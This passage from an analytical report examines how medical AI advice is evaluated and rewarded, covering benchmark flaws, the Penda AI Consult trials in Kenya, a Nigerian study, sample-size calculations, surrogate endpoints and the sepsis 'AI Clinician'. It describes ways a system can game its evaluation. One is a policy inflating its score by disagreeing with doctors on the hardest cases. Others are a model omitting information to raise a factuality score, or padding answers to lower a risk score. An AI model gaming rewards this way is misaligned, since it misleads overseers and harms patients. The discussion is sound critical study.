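Some questions have no correct answer because a necessary fact is missing. In *Medmarks* (2026), a practicing physician reviewed samples from popular medical benchmarks and found MedQA questions that refer to a missing photograph or ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing even on these questions.

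Answer options can also supply part of a question. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options, the models' average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. They take the drop as evidence that models depend on the options, and that is probably the main reason for it. But an exam key identifies only the best of the listed answers. Without the list, a model may give a reasonable answer that the examiner never considered and be marked wrong. Developers who turn exam questions into open-ended training questions should check for other reasonable answers.

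Real cases can also lack information. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses a public collection of photos people took of their own skin. Three dermatologists had reviewed 716 of the cases, and all three considered the images good enough to judge in only 318. In a clinic, they could have examined the skin in person or asked how long the rash had been there.

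The simplest remedy is to accept "cannot be determined" as a correct answer. Ye and colleagues did this for MedCalc-Bench, which included a question requiring a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low. They kept such questions and changed the label to "N/A", so a model earned credit for declining to calculate. Lu and colleagues test something similar by asking about a tumor index that doesn't exist. A good answer is to reject the index instead of inventing a value for it.

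For a patient, though, a question is often more useful than "cannot be determined". To use invented numbers for the parent of the feverish baby, suppose there is a 10% chance that the baby is under three months old and needs urgent assessment. Suppose also that the penalty is 100 points for a missed emergency, 5 for a needless trip to hospital and 1 for an extra question.

| Response | Expected cost |
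|---|---|
| Advise care at home | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| Advise going to hospital | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| Ask the baby's age, then advise | 1 |

Asking is best because the reply could change the advice. If the parent had already said the child was four, the same question would only waste time. Rewarding every question would probably produce a model that asks too many. A better design would use a simulated patient who knows the missing facts and reveals them when asked. The reward would score the final advice and subtract a small penalty for each question.

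### True statements that mislead

An answer can also mislead when every statement in it is true and the question includes all the necessary details. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 and causes serious bleeding in 3 people in 1,000. A model could correctly write that the drug "halves the risk of a heart attack" and that "most people take it without problems". A patient would reasonably conclude that the drug is worth taking, although it causes three serious bleeds for every heart attack it prevents.

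Adding the bleeding risk may not be enough. The model could put it in the last line of a long answer, or give the benefit as a percentage and the harm as a small fraction. A rubric could require both figures to appear near the start and in the same form.

A more general test would measure what readers come to believe. A developer could show the answer to people who don't know the subject, ask them how many out of 1,000 patients the drug helps and harms, and score their estimates. This would penalize omissions and false emphasis without requiring a list of every way to mislead. It would be too slow for routine training, and a language model would be a poor substitute for the readers if it could already give the right numbers without the answer. Still, testing a sample of answers could reveal misleading patterns that a fact check can't detect.

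### Weighing errors by harm

Most of the fact checks described so far count every false claim equally. To estimate harm, a developer needs to know how many errors of each type a model makes, how likely somebody is to act on them, and how bad the result would be. If $n_i$ is the number of errors of type $i$, $a_i$ the chance that somebody acts on one, and $s_i$ its severity, the expected harm is

$$H = \sum_i n_i\,a_i\,s_i$$

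The table compares two models over 1,000 answers each, with invented numbers.

| Type of error | Chance of acting on it | Severity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year for a drug's approval | 10% | 1 | 45 | 17 |
| Needless advice to see a doctor | 50% | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Dangerous dose | 20% | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Total errors | | | 50 | 20 |
| Expected harm | | | 29.5 | 211.7 |

Model B makes fewer than half as many errors but causes about seven times as much expected harm. It remains worse as long as a dangerous dose is at least nine times as bad as a needless appointment, so the exact weights hardly matter here. Developers who can't agree on weights can use the same check to see whether their choice of model depends on them.

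Severe errors are also easy to miss in testing. If a model recommends a dangerous dose once in 1,000 answers on average, a test of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no such error. To catch these errors, developers need extra test questions about high-risk drugs and emergencies.

Rubric weights already reflect some of the difference in harm between errors, but their range is narrow. On Baichuan's scale, the heaviest penalty is ten times the lightest, while a fatal dose does far more than ten times the harm of a wrong date.

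Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes an automatic score for risky language. It searches an answer for phrases that tell a patient to start or stop a treatment, give a dose, forbid something, call for urgent care or discourage it, mention a high-risk drug, or express unwarranted certainty. Each phrase $p$ has a weight $w_p$, which Doshi set by hand. For an answer $x$ of $|x|$ tokens, with $n_p$ marking whether the phrase appears, the score is

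$$\text{RSHS}(x) = \frac{\sum_p w_p\,n_p}{1+\log(1+|x|)}$$

Doshi tested three small FLAN-T5 models on 200 invented patient questions. The largest model gave treatment instructions in 31% of its answers and urgent advice in 33.5%, compared with 2.5% and 2% for the middle-sized one. An ordinary error count might not have shown these differences.

The risk score doesn't show which model is safer, because it ignores whether the advice is correct. In one test question, a patient who has had chest tightness and shortness of breath for hours asks whether to wait at home. "Go to the emergency room" would raise the score, while "chest tightness has many causes" probably wouldn't. The same phrase also scores lower in a longer answer. With natural logarithms, a phrase of weight 1 scores 0.30 in an answer of 9 tokens and 0.18 in one of 99, so padding would make the same dangerous instruction look safer.

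Doshi presents the score as a way to compare models, not as a detector of hallucinations or a standard for deployment. As a training reward, it would discourage the advice that a patient with chest pain needs. A better reward would apply severity weights only to claims that a verifier finds false and to important warnings that the answer omits. Physicians could then focus on checking the verifier's decisions about the most heavily weighted claims.

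Somebody still has to choose the weights, and patients may reasonably want different ones. Suppose a drug to prevent blood clots would avert 3 strokes and cause 2 serious bleeds in every 100 people like the patient. If she thinks a stroke is as bad as three serious bleeds, averting 3 strokes is equivalent to averting 9 bleeds, which outweighs the 2 the drug causes, so she should take it. If she thinks a serious bleed is twice as bad as a stroke, perhaps because she watched a relative die of one, the 2 bleeds are as bad as 4 strokes, which outweighs the 3 the drug averts, so she should decline.

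Physicians know more than most patients about how likely strokes and bleeds are and what usually follows, but they can't infer from this how much a particular patient fears each one. A panel of patients and clinicians could set default weights for training and publish them. For choices like this one, the reward could depend on whether the model gets the facts right (the 3 strokes and the 2 bleeds) and asks the patient which she would rather avoid, without treating either decision as correct.

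## Whether more accurate answers improve patients' health

Medical advice from a model improves a patient's health only if the advice is correct, it leads someone to do something they would not otherwise have done, and that action changes the patient's outcome. An exam score measures only the first condition.

Suppose a model comments on 1,000 clinic visits and gives the right advice in 900. In 820 of those visits the clinician already had the right plan, so the advice could correct the plan in the other 80. Clinicians act on it in 40 of these, and in 4 the change improves the patient's health.

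The same steps apply to wrong advice. Suppose 20 of the 100 wrong answers would replace a good plan with a bad one, and clinicians again act on half of them. The table compares this model with one that makes half as many errors, keeping the other invented proportions the same.

| Per 1,000 visits | 90% of advice right | 95% of advice right |
|---|---|---|
| Useful corrections | 80 | 84 |
| Useful corrections that clinicians act on | 40 | 42 |
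| Patients helped | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Harmful changes proposed | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful changes that clinicians act on | 10 | 5 |
| Patients harmed | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Net benefit | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Halving the model's errors raises the net benefit by 0.7 patients per 1,000 visits. Most of that gain comes from avoiding harm, because clinicians already know most of the extra right answers. The gain would be larger if the model improved mainly on cases that clinicians get wrong. Patients would also benefit more if clinicians acted on three-quarters of the useful corrections instead of half. The less accurate model would then help 6 patients per 1,000 visits, provided that clinicians didn't also become more willing to follow bad advice.

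WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit in Nairobi where advice from an AI tool that double-checks clinicians' work seems to have mattered. A clinician named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, which can be a sign of a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and credited the tool. She referred the infant to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started medication.

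### Harm without hallucination

The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a private company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. It sends the clinician's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays the model's advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on physicians' review of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had used the tool.

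The reviewers found hallucinations in 50 of the model's responses (3.4%) and judged that 1,455 (99%) agreed wholly or mostly with local guidelines. But they also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%), 37 with major safety concerns and 78 with minor ones. Only 14 responses departed from the guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses agreed wholly or mostly with them. At least 65 of the harmful responses contained no hallucination.

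A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't guarantee a low harm rate. Many of the hallucinations were misread abbreviations or drug names. In one, the model took "FGC" to mean "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". A clinician would notice that mistake immediately. The harmful responses most often recommended an unsuitable drug (54 cases) or left out a serious possible diagnosis (37 cases). A fact check could miss either problem, as with the advice about the feverish baby.

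Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) reached the clinicians' final notes, 25 fully and 42 partly. The reviewers had safety concerns about the clinicians' original notes in 547 visits, and the model's advice led to changes that reduced the risk in 118 of these (22%). In 362 visits, the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

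That comparison probably makes clinicians look more gullible than they were. When the researchers re-examined the responses with major concerns, they found that many of the concerns were matters of judgment and that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. That treatment would appear in the final notes whether or not the clinician read the advice. A single reviewer had flagged 10 of the 37 major concerns. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better or worse with the tool.

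### The Kenyan trial

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), a larger study at Penda, did compare clinicians with and without the tool. It covered 39,849 visits and reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI, which supplies the underlying model, was a partner in the study. Reviewers judged the errors from patients' records, so the result concerns the documented quality of care.

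Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the study as one of the first randomized trials of how generative AI affects patients' outcomes. The trial took place at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat patients without a doctor present, to work with or without a newer version of AI Consult. This version still used GPT-4o, but it checked the notes automatically instead of only when the clinician pressed a button.

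The officers treated 9,691 patients in the trial. Researchers telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days later, and physicians who didn't know which group each patient was in decided whether the treatment had failed. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event. Safety events ranged from an inappropriate prescription or a missed diagnosis to death, so even this outcome mixes harm to patients with errors in their care.

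Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds of failure, which are the number of failures divided by the number of other patients, were 1.08 times as high with the tool. But the trial's main result, after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinical officers, was an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

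If 2.0% of patients have a treatment failure without the tool, an odds ratio of 0.77 means that about 1.5% do with it. The ends of the interval correspond to 1.1% and 2.2%, so the tool could prevent more than 40% of failures or cause a few extra. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other. Those are small shares of all patients, but not negligible compared with the roughly 100 failures in each group.

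### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The researchers randomized clinical officers, not patients, so the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the tool group and 9% of the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the tool group and 13% of the control group. Some clinics may have sicker patients, or patients who are quicker to come back, and a group with more patients from those clinics will have more failures whether or not its clinicians use the tool.

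An invented example with two clinics produces the same reversal.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 35 of 3,500 (1.0%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 95 of 5,000 (1.9%) | 105 of 5,000 (2.1%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because most of its patients attended clinic A, where failures are more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis shows the reduction because it compares patients within each clinic.

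Agweyu and colleagues don't discuss the reversal. The uneven mix of clinics is a likely but unproven explanation. Their adjustment also allows for differences between clinical officers. If one officer in the tool group saw many patients and had an unusually high failure rate, that officer would affect the raw total more than the adjusted result.

The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model fitted to fewer than 200 failures. Adjusting further for patients' age, sex, diagnosis and other factors gave 0.72, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.03. In another analysis, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the tool. This is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

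### Better notes or better care

Expert reviewers also read the notes from 2,000 visits in the trial. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. For example, if 70% of treatment plans were appropriate without the tool, about 80% would be appropriate with it.

Some of this improvement may be in the writing, because AI Consult let clinical officers copy its suggestions into their notes, and a fluent, complete note can look like better care. The trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics, the misuse of malaria drugs, or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, although the estimates were imprecise. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about $0.15 per patient, so the tool seems to have changed some prescriptions. Running the model cost $0.04 per patient.

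The tool marks its most serious concerns with a red alert, and the reviewers examined 1,000 of these. They rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. For these alerts, at least, patients probably lost more of the potential benefit because officers didn't act on good advice than because the advice was bad.

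Better diagnoses and plans may not yet have made patients in the trial healthier. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, so there was little room for improvement. Many primary care patients have infections that clear up by themselves, so a more accurate diagnosis may not change how they feel two weeks later. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback, so the tool may have had fewer mistakes to correct.

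Alternatively, the tool may help, but the trial was too small to show it. The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, an odds ratio of about 0.49. That ratio lies just outside the confidence interval, so the trial is fairly good evidence against a benefit that large. But it can't distinguish a one-quarter reduction in failures from no effect. The two-week follow-up would also miss most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure or finding a heart defect in an infant.

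Evidence from Nigeria makes the better notes less reassuring. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 visits at two clinics in Kano. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later graded both plans without being told which was which. The model's advice never affected anyone's treatment, so the study cannot show whether it improved patients' health, but the physicians who graded the plans had met the patients.

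The health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of visits, and in 95% they said the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians found errors in 64.2% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans with missing medication fell by 2.5 points, but useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

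Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic physicians who had never met the patients to grade the plans for 59 of them from the written notes. These physicians judged that the model's feedback had reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. For the same patients, the physicians at the clinics found a reduction of 3.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers chose patients whose original plan looked harmful or whose rating had changed a lot, so the sample was not typical.

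The academic physicians may have been right. The two groups seemed to disagree mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics had more training and may have better understood the long-term value of treating these patients, while the clinic physicians may have had a better idea of whether a particular patient would keep taking the tablets.

Laboratory tests don't depend on either group's opinion. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests for patients who had no symptoms or tested negative (48% of patients instead of 52%). But they ordered more such tests for urinary infections (11% instead of 7%) and for anemia (13% instead of 8%). They missed about as many people with these conditions as before.

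The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. When a tool gives equal numbers of good and bad suggestions to people who can't tell them apart, their plans will change often without improving much.

### How many patients a trial needs

The number of patients a trial needs depends mostly on how small a difference it has to detect. Suppose the failure rate is $p_1$ without a tool and $p_2$ with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

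$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the bracket is 0.0344 and the denominator is 0.000025, so $n$ is about 10,800. This assumes that every patient provides independent information. In the Kenyan trial, patients who saw the same clinical officer probably had similar results for that reason alone, so the researchers multiplied the required number by a "design effect" of 1.5, which raises it to 16,200 in each group.

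| Change in the failure rate | Patients per group | With a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 2.0% to 1.6% | 17,300 | 26,000 |
| 0.4% to 0.3% | 55,000 | 82,000 |

The Kenyan trial had about 4,700 patients in each group. If the tool really lowers failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, which is close to the adjusted estimate, a trial that size had only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference. The third row shows the trial size needed to detect the 4 patients per 1,000 helped by the invented model, ignoring any harm it did.

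The last row resembles the trial's results for death or hospital admission, which occurred in 17 patients without the tool and 14 with it. Agweyu and colleagues report that studying such rare events might require more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend their trial. The reviewers did not attribute any of the deaths or admissions to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues describe it as safe but warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

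A trial of higher-risk patients can be smaller. If the failure rate without the tool is 10% and the tool again prevents a quarter of failures, detecting the fall to 7.5% takes about 2,000 patients in each group, or 3,000 with the same design effect. The result would apply only to similar patients, but good advice matters most for them.

The cardiologist Eric Topol describes a randomized trial in which an AI alert did reduce deaths. The system, which was not a language model, warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying, and the alert typically led them to move those patients to intensive care. A benefit was probably easier to detect in this trial than in the Kenyan clinics because the patients were at high risk and doctors had a clear action to take.

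### When patients ask for advice themselves

In Kenya and Nigeria, a trained person stood between the model and the patient. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when people consult a model directly. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems and asked what service the patient needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions might be the cause. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

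When the researchers gave the full accounts directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People who used those models did so less than 34.5% of the time. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one. The models alone chose the right service 56.3% of the time, while the groups using them did so no more than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the group without a chatbot.

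Some of the loss occurred before the models had enough information to give good advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and the user supplied more later in only 7 of those 16. Across all the study's conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

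Users lost more of the relevant conditions when they decided which suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. The users' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so users were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions. The scoring may exaggerate this loss somewhat. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, which favored the models' longer lists.

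The models' exam scores did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues tested the models on MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients did not predict the failures much better. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results were unrelated to which cases real people found difficult. This is a problem for developers who want to use simulated patients to reward models for asking good questions, because a simulated patient may volunteer or understand things that a real one would not.

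The participants weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might read the advice more carefully or might panic. The researchers collected the conversations in 2024, so newer models may be better at drawing out missing details, though a higher exam score alone would be poor evidence of that.

### Comparing rewards in a trial

None of these trials compared two ways of rewarding a model. The Kenyan trial compared clinicians with and without GPT-4o, and the Oxford study compared three existing models with people's usual sources. Even a clear benefit would not have shown that a factuality penalty or a physician's rubric caused it.

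A planned American trial with a similar design will randomize 1,000 intensive-care patients to treatment with or without a language model's advice, according to MedPath's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes*. Its primary outcome is medical errors, which are more common than deaths and so easier to study with 1,000 patients. According to ClinicalTrialsFind, the model is ChatGPT-5 and the main data are due by the end of 2028.

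A trial comparing two rewards would probably have to be far larger than one comparing a tool with no tool, because both groups would get advice and most of it would be the same. If the failure rate without advice is 2.0%, the two invented models, with net benefits of 3.0 and 3.7 patients per 1,000, would lower it to 1.70% and 1.63%. Detecting the difference between those two rates would take about 525,000 patients in each group, or nearly 800,000 with the Kenyan design effect. Penda's 16 clinics handled 78,366 consultations in three months of 2024. At that rate, they would need about five years to supply enough patients, and developers would have replaced both models long before then.

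## Using patient outcomes to choose or train rewards

Developers could use patient outcomes to test whether a proxy, such as a factuality score, is worth rewarding. Once a proxy passes, they can train the model with it without waiting for more patient outcomes. Alternatively, developers could reward the model directly when patients recover. This avoids the risk of choosing a bad proxy, but the model can learn only from advice whose results have been recorded.

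### When a proxy is worth rewarding

Drug researchers have long faced the same choice, because waiting for heart attacks or deaths makes trials slow and expensive. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives high blood pressure as a well-accepted substitute for such outcomes. Lowering blood pressure brings no immediate benefit, but earlier trials had amply shown that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes. Researchers testing a new blood pressure drug therefore only have to show that it lowers blood pressure.

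The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows what can happen without that evidence. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. The trial tested whether this saved lives. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but patients taking them had 2.5 times the risk of death of those on placebo, so the researchers stopped the trial after an average of 10 months.

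A proxy for patient outcomes, such as a factuality score, is valid if raising it through training also improves those outcomes. A correlation between the two is not enough to show this. For example, answers about hay fever probably contain fewer false claims than answers about sepsis, and hay fever is far less deadly. A developer would therefore find that higher factuality scores go with better outcomes, even if raising the scores helped no patients.

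How a model raises its factuality score also matters. It can correct a wrong interval between doses of gentamicin or leave the interval out. Both changes can raise the score, but only the correction helps the nurse. A score that proved valid for one training method could therefore be invalid for another that makes it easier to leave information out.

A proxy can also work for some patients and fail others. Many American health systems use an algorithm to decide who should get extra help with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues studied one that predicted each patient's future health spending. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost efficiently summarizes a person's needs and is available in many datasets. But Black patients have less access to care, so the health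 system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Spending was the wrong target, so predicting it better would not have solved the problem. Some measures that look like patient outcomes have the same weakness. If a reward counts hospital admission as a failure, a patient who needed a hospital but couldn't afford one counts as a success. Developers should therefore contact patients instead of relying on billing records, and check the results separately for different groups.

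### A trial that compares rewards

To test a factuality reward, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one with a physician-written rubric and one with the same rubric plus a penalty for false claims. Each clinic would switch between the copies monthly in a random order, so that researchers could compare its results under both. Neither the staff nor the people who phoned patients afterward would know which copy was in use.

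Following up every patient could require half a million people in each group. The researchers could instead run both copies on every visit, show the clinician advice from only one, and follow up just the visits where the advice differed in something important, such as the drug, the dose or a referral.

Suppose the two copies give different advice in 5% of visits, and in those visits treatment fails for 10% of patients with one copy and 8% with the other. If the overall failure rate is 2.0% with the worse copy, it is 1.9% with the better one. The table uses the same sample-size formula as before.

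| | Follow up all visits | Follow up only visits where advice differs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates to tell apart | 2.0% and 1.9% | 10% and 8% |
| Patients to follow up, per group | 300,000 | 3,200 |
| Visits needed, per group | 300,000 | 64,000 |

With the Kenyan trial's design effect of 1.5, the smaller design needs about 192,000 visits in total, which clinics as busy as Penda's could supply in seven or eight months. The researchers would have to define an important difference before they knew any outcomes, and compare the copies on notes written before the clinician saw any advice, since the advice could change what the clinician wrote. The invented effect is also fairly large, and if it were half the size, the trial would need roughly four times as many visits.

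One comparison would not be enough to validate the factuality score, because penalizing factual errors might also change the length or tone of the answers. By comparing models trained with several different rewards, researchers could see whether larger gains in the score went with larger gains in patients' health.

Even if a score is a valid proxy for health, some trials will probably improve the score without clearly improving health. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* reports that simulated cancer screening trials had, on average, a 76% chance of a significant result for advanced cancer, the surrogate, but a 37% chance for cancer deaths. The Kenyan trial found better notes and an uncertain effect on patients, but this doesn't prove that note quality is a bad proxy.

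### Survival as a reward in sepsis

The best-known attempt to reward survival directly is *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018), which did not involve a language model. In sepsis, a severe infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors give fluids into a vein and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but the doses of each vary widely between doctors. The study used RL to look for better doses in the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston.

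The AI Clinician divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks. It uses 48 measurements and other details to assign each block to one of 750 groups of similar cases, which serve as the states. The possible actions are 25 combinations of five fluid doses and five vasopressor doses. The reward is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and there are no intermediate rewards. From the records, the system estimates how often patients move from one state to another after each action, then works out which actions lead to the best expected survival.

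Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of the AI Clinician's policy at 84.5 and that of the doctors' treatment at 56.9, using records of 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. Without discounting for time, those values correspond to survival rates of about 92% and 78%. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to its recommendations.

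A gain that large should invite suspicion. Komorowski and colleagues noted that 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new treatments for sepsis had failed. They said the AI Clinician needed testing in clinical trials because it had not treated anybody. The estimates came entirely from patients whom doctors had treated using their own judgment.

### Evaluating new treatment with old records

Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often, so a helpful treatment can look harmful. Suppose a vasopressor lowers the death rate from 50% to 40% in severe sepsis and from 10% to 8% in mild sepsis. Doctors give it to 900 of 1,000 severe patients but only 100 of 1,000 mild ones. Then 37% of treated patients die, compared with 14% of untreated patients. Researchers call this confounding by severity.

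Researchers can adjust for severity only as far as the records describe it. A doctor may give more fluid because a patient looks gray and confused, without recording either sign. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, point out that no statistical test can confirm that a dataset contains every such factor. They trained a similar system on sepsis records from the same Boston database, and it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm estimated that treatment doctors rarely tried might work better.

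To estimate how patients would do under a new policy, researchers use off-policy evaluation. A common form reweights the old records so that patients whose treatment resembled the new policy count for more. The weight of a record with $T$ decisions is

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_e$ is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\pi_b$ is the probability that the clinicians would. When the new policy recommends only one action in each state, the weight is zero if any recorded action differs from its recommendation.

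Few records match the policy's action at every decision. If clinicians chose that action half the time, the chance that a record matches over ten decisions is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000. Each matching record then gets a weight of 1,024 to make up for the excluded records. A database of 10,000 patients would have about ten matching records, so one more death among them would raise the estimated death rate by about 10 percentage points.

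Of the 3,855 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test data, on average only 25 had a weight above zero. Those 25 stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for all patients. One estimator gave a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors a higher value than any other policy they tried. Only patients who had received neither treatment matched this policy, and they were at lower risk to begin with.

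They also tested the argument that patients do best when their doctors' doses match the recommended ones. The same pattern appeared for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-wrote this critique, which came out a few months before their own paper used a similar comparison to support the AI Clinician.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that a policy of giving no drugs had also scored better than the doctors in most runs of the AI Clinician study. They argued that a policy could improve its score by disagreeing with doctors on the hardest cases, because those patients' deaths would then be left out of its evaluation but still counted in the doctors'. Their own version of the system recommended no treatment for one patient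 during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that Jeter and colleagues had used different patients and a different model. They agreed that the no-drug estimate covered only the healthiest patients, but pointed out that the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave, so the same bias could hardly explain its score. They had also limited the AI Clinician to actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action.

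The reply shows that the AI Clinician had not simply learned to withhold treatment, but it is less convincing about the evaluation. In the other 237 states, at most one patient in twenty had received the recommended action, so very few records could match the AI Clinician's recommendations over several decisions. Komorowski and colleagues also suggested that "external factors" probably explained why doctors had tolerated such low blood pressure in the patient Jeter and colleagues described. That is plausible, but unrecorded reasons for treatment make these estimates unreliable.

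Both sides agreed that the system was not ready for patients. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) later assessed it against four hazards in sepsis treatment in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to test how its suggestions affect prescribing. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used experts' ratings of the possible doses to examine how AI advice changes critical care physicians' choices. None of these studies establishes that patients live longer. A recent review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluids as retrospective and useful mainly for generating hypotheses.

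### Assigning credit for a late outcome

Even with perfect records, survival would be a poor reward for a single piece of advice. Suppose the right advice lowers a patient's risk of death from 10% to 8%. The model would lose points for the 8 in 100 patients who die after getting the right advice and gain points for the 90 in 100 who survive after getting the wrong advice. Telling these death rates apart reliably takes about 3,200 patients per group, as in the sketched trial. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) makes a similar point about sepsis, where treatment decisions matter greatly on average but their effect on one patient is largely unknowable.

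Written advice makes the problem worse. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, show what would happen if developers trained a language model directly on survival. Each training step would follow

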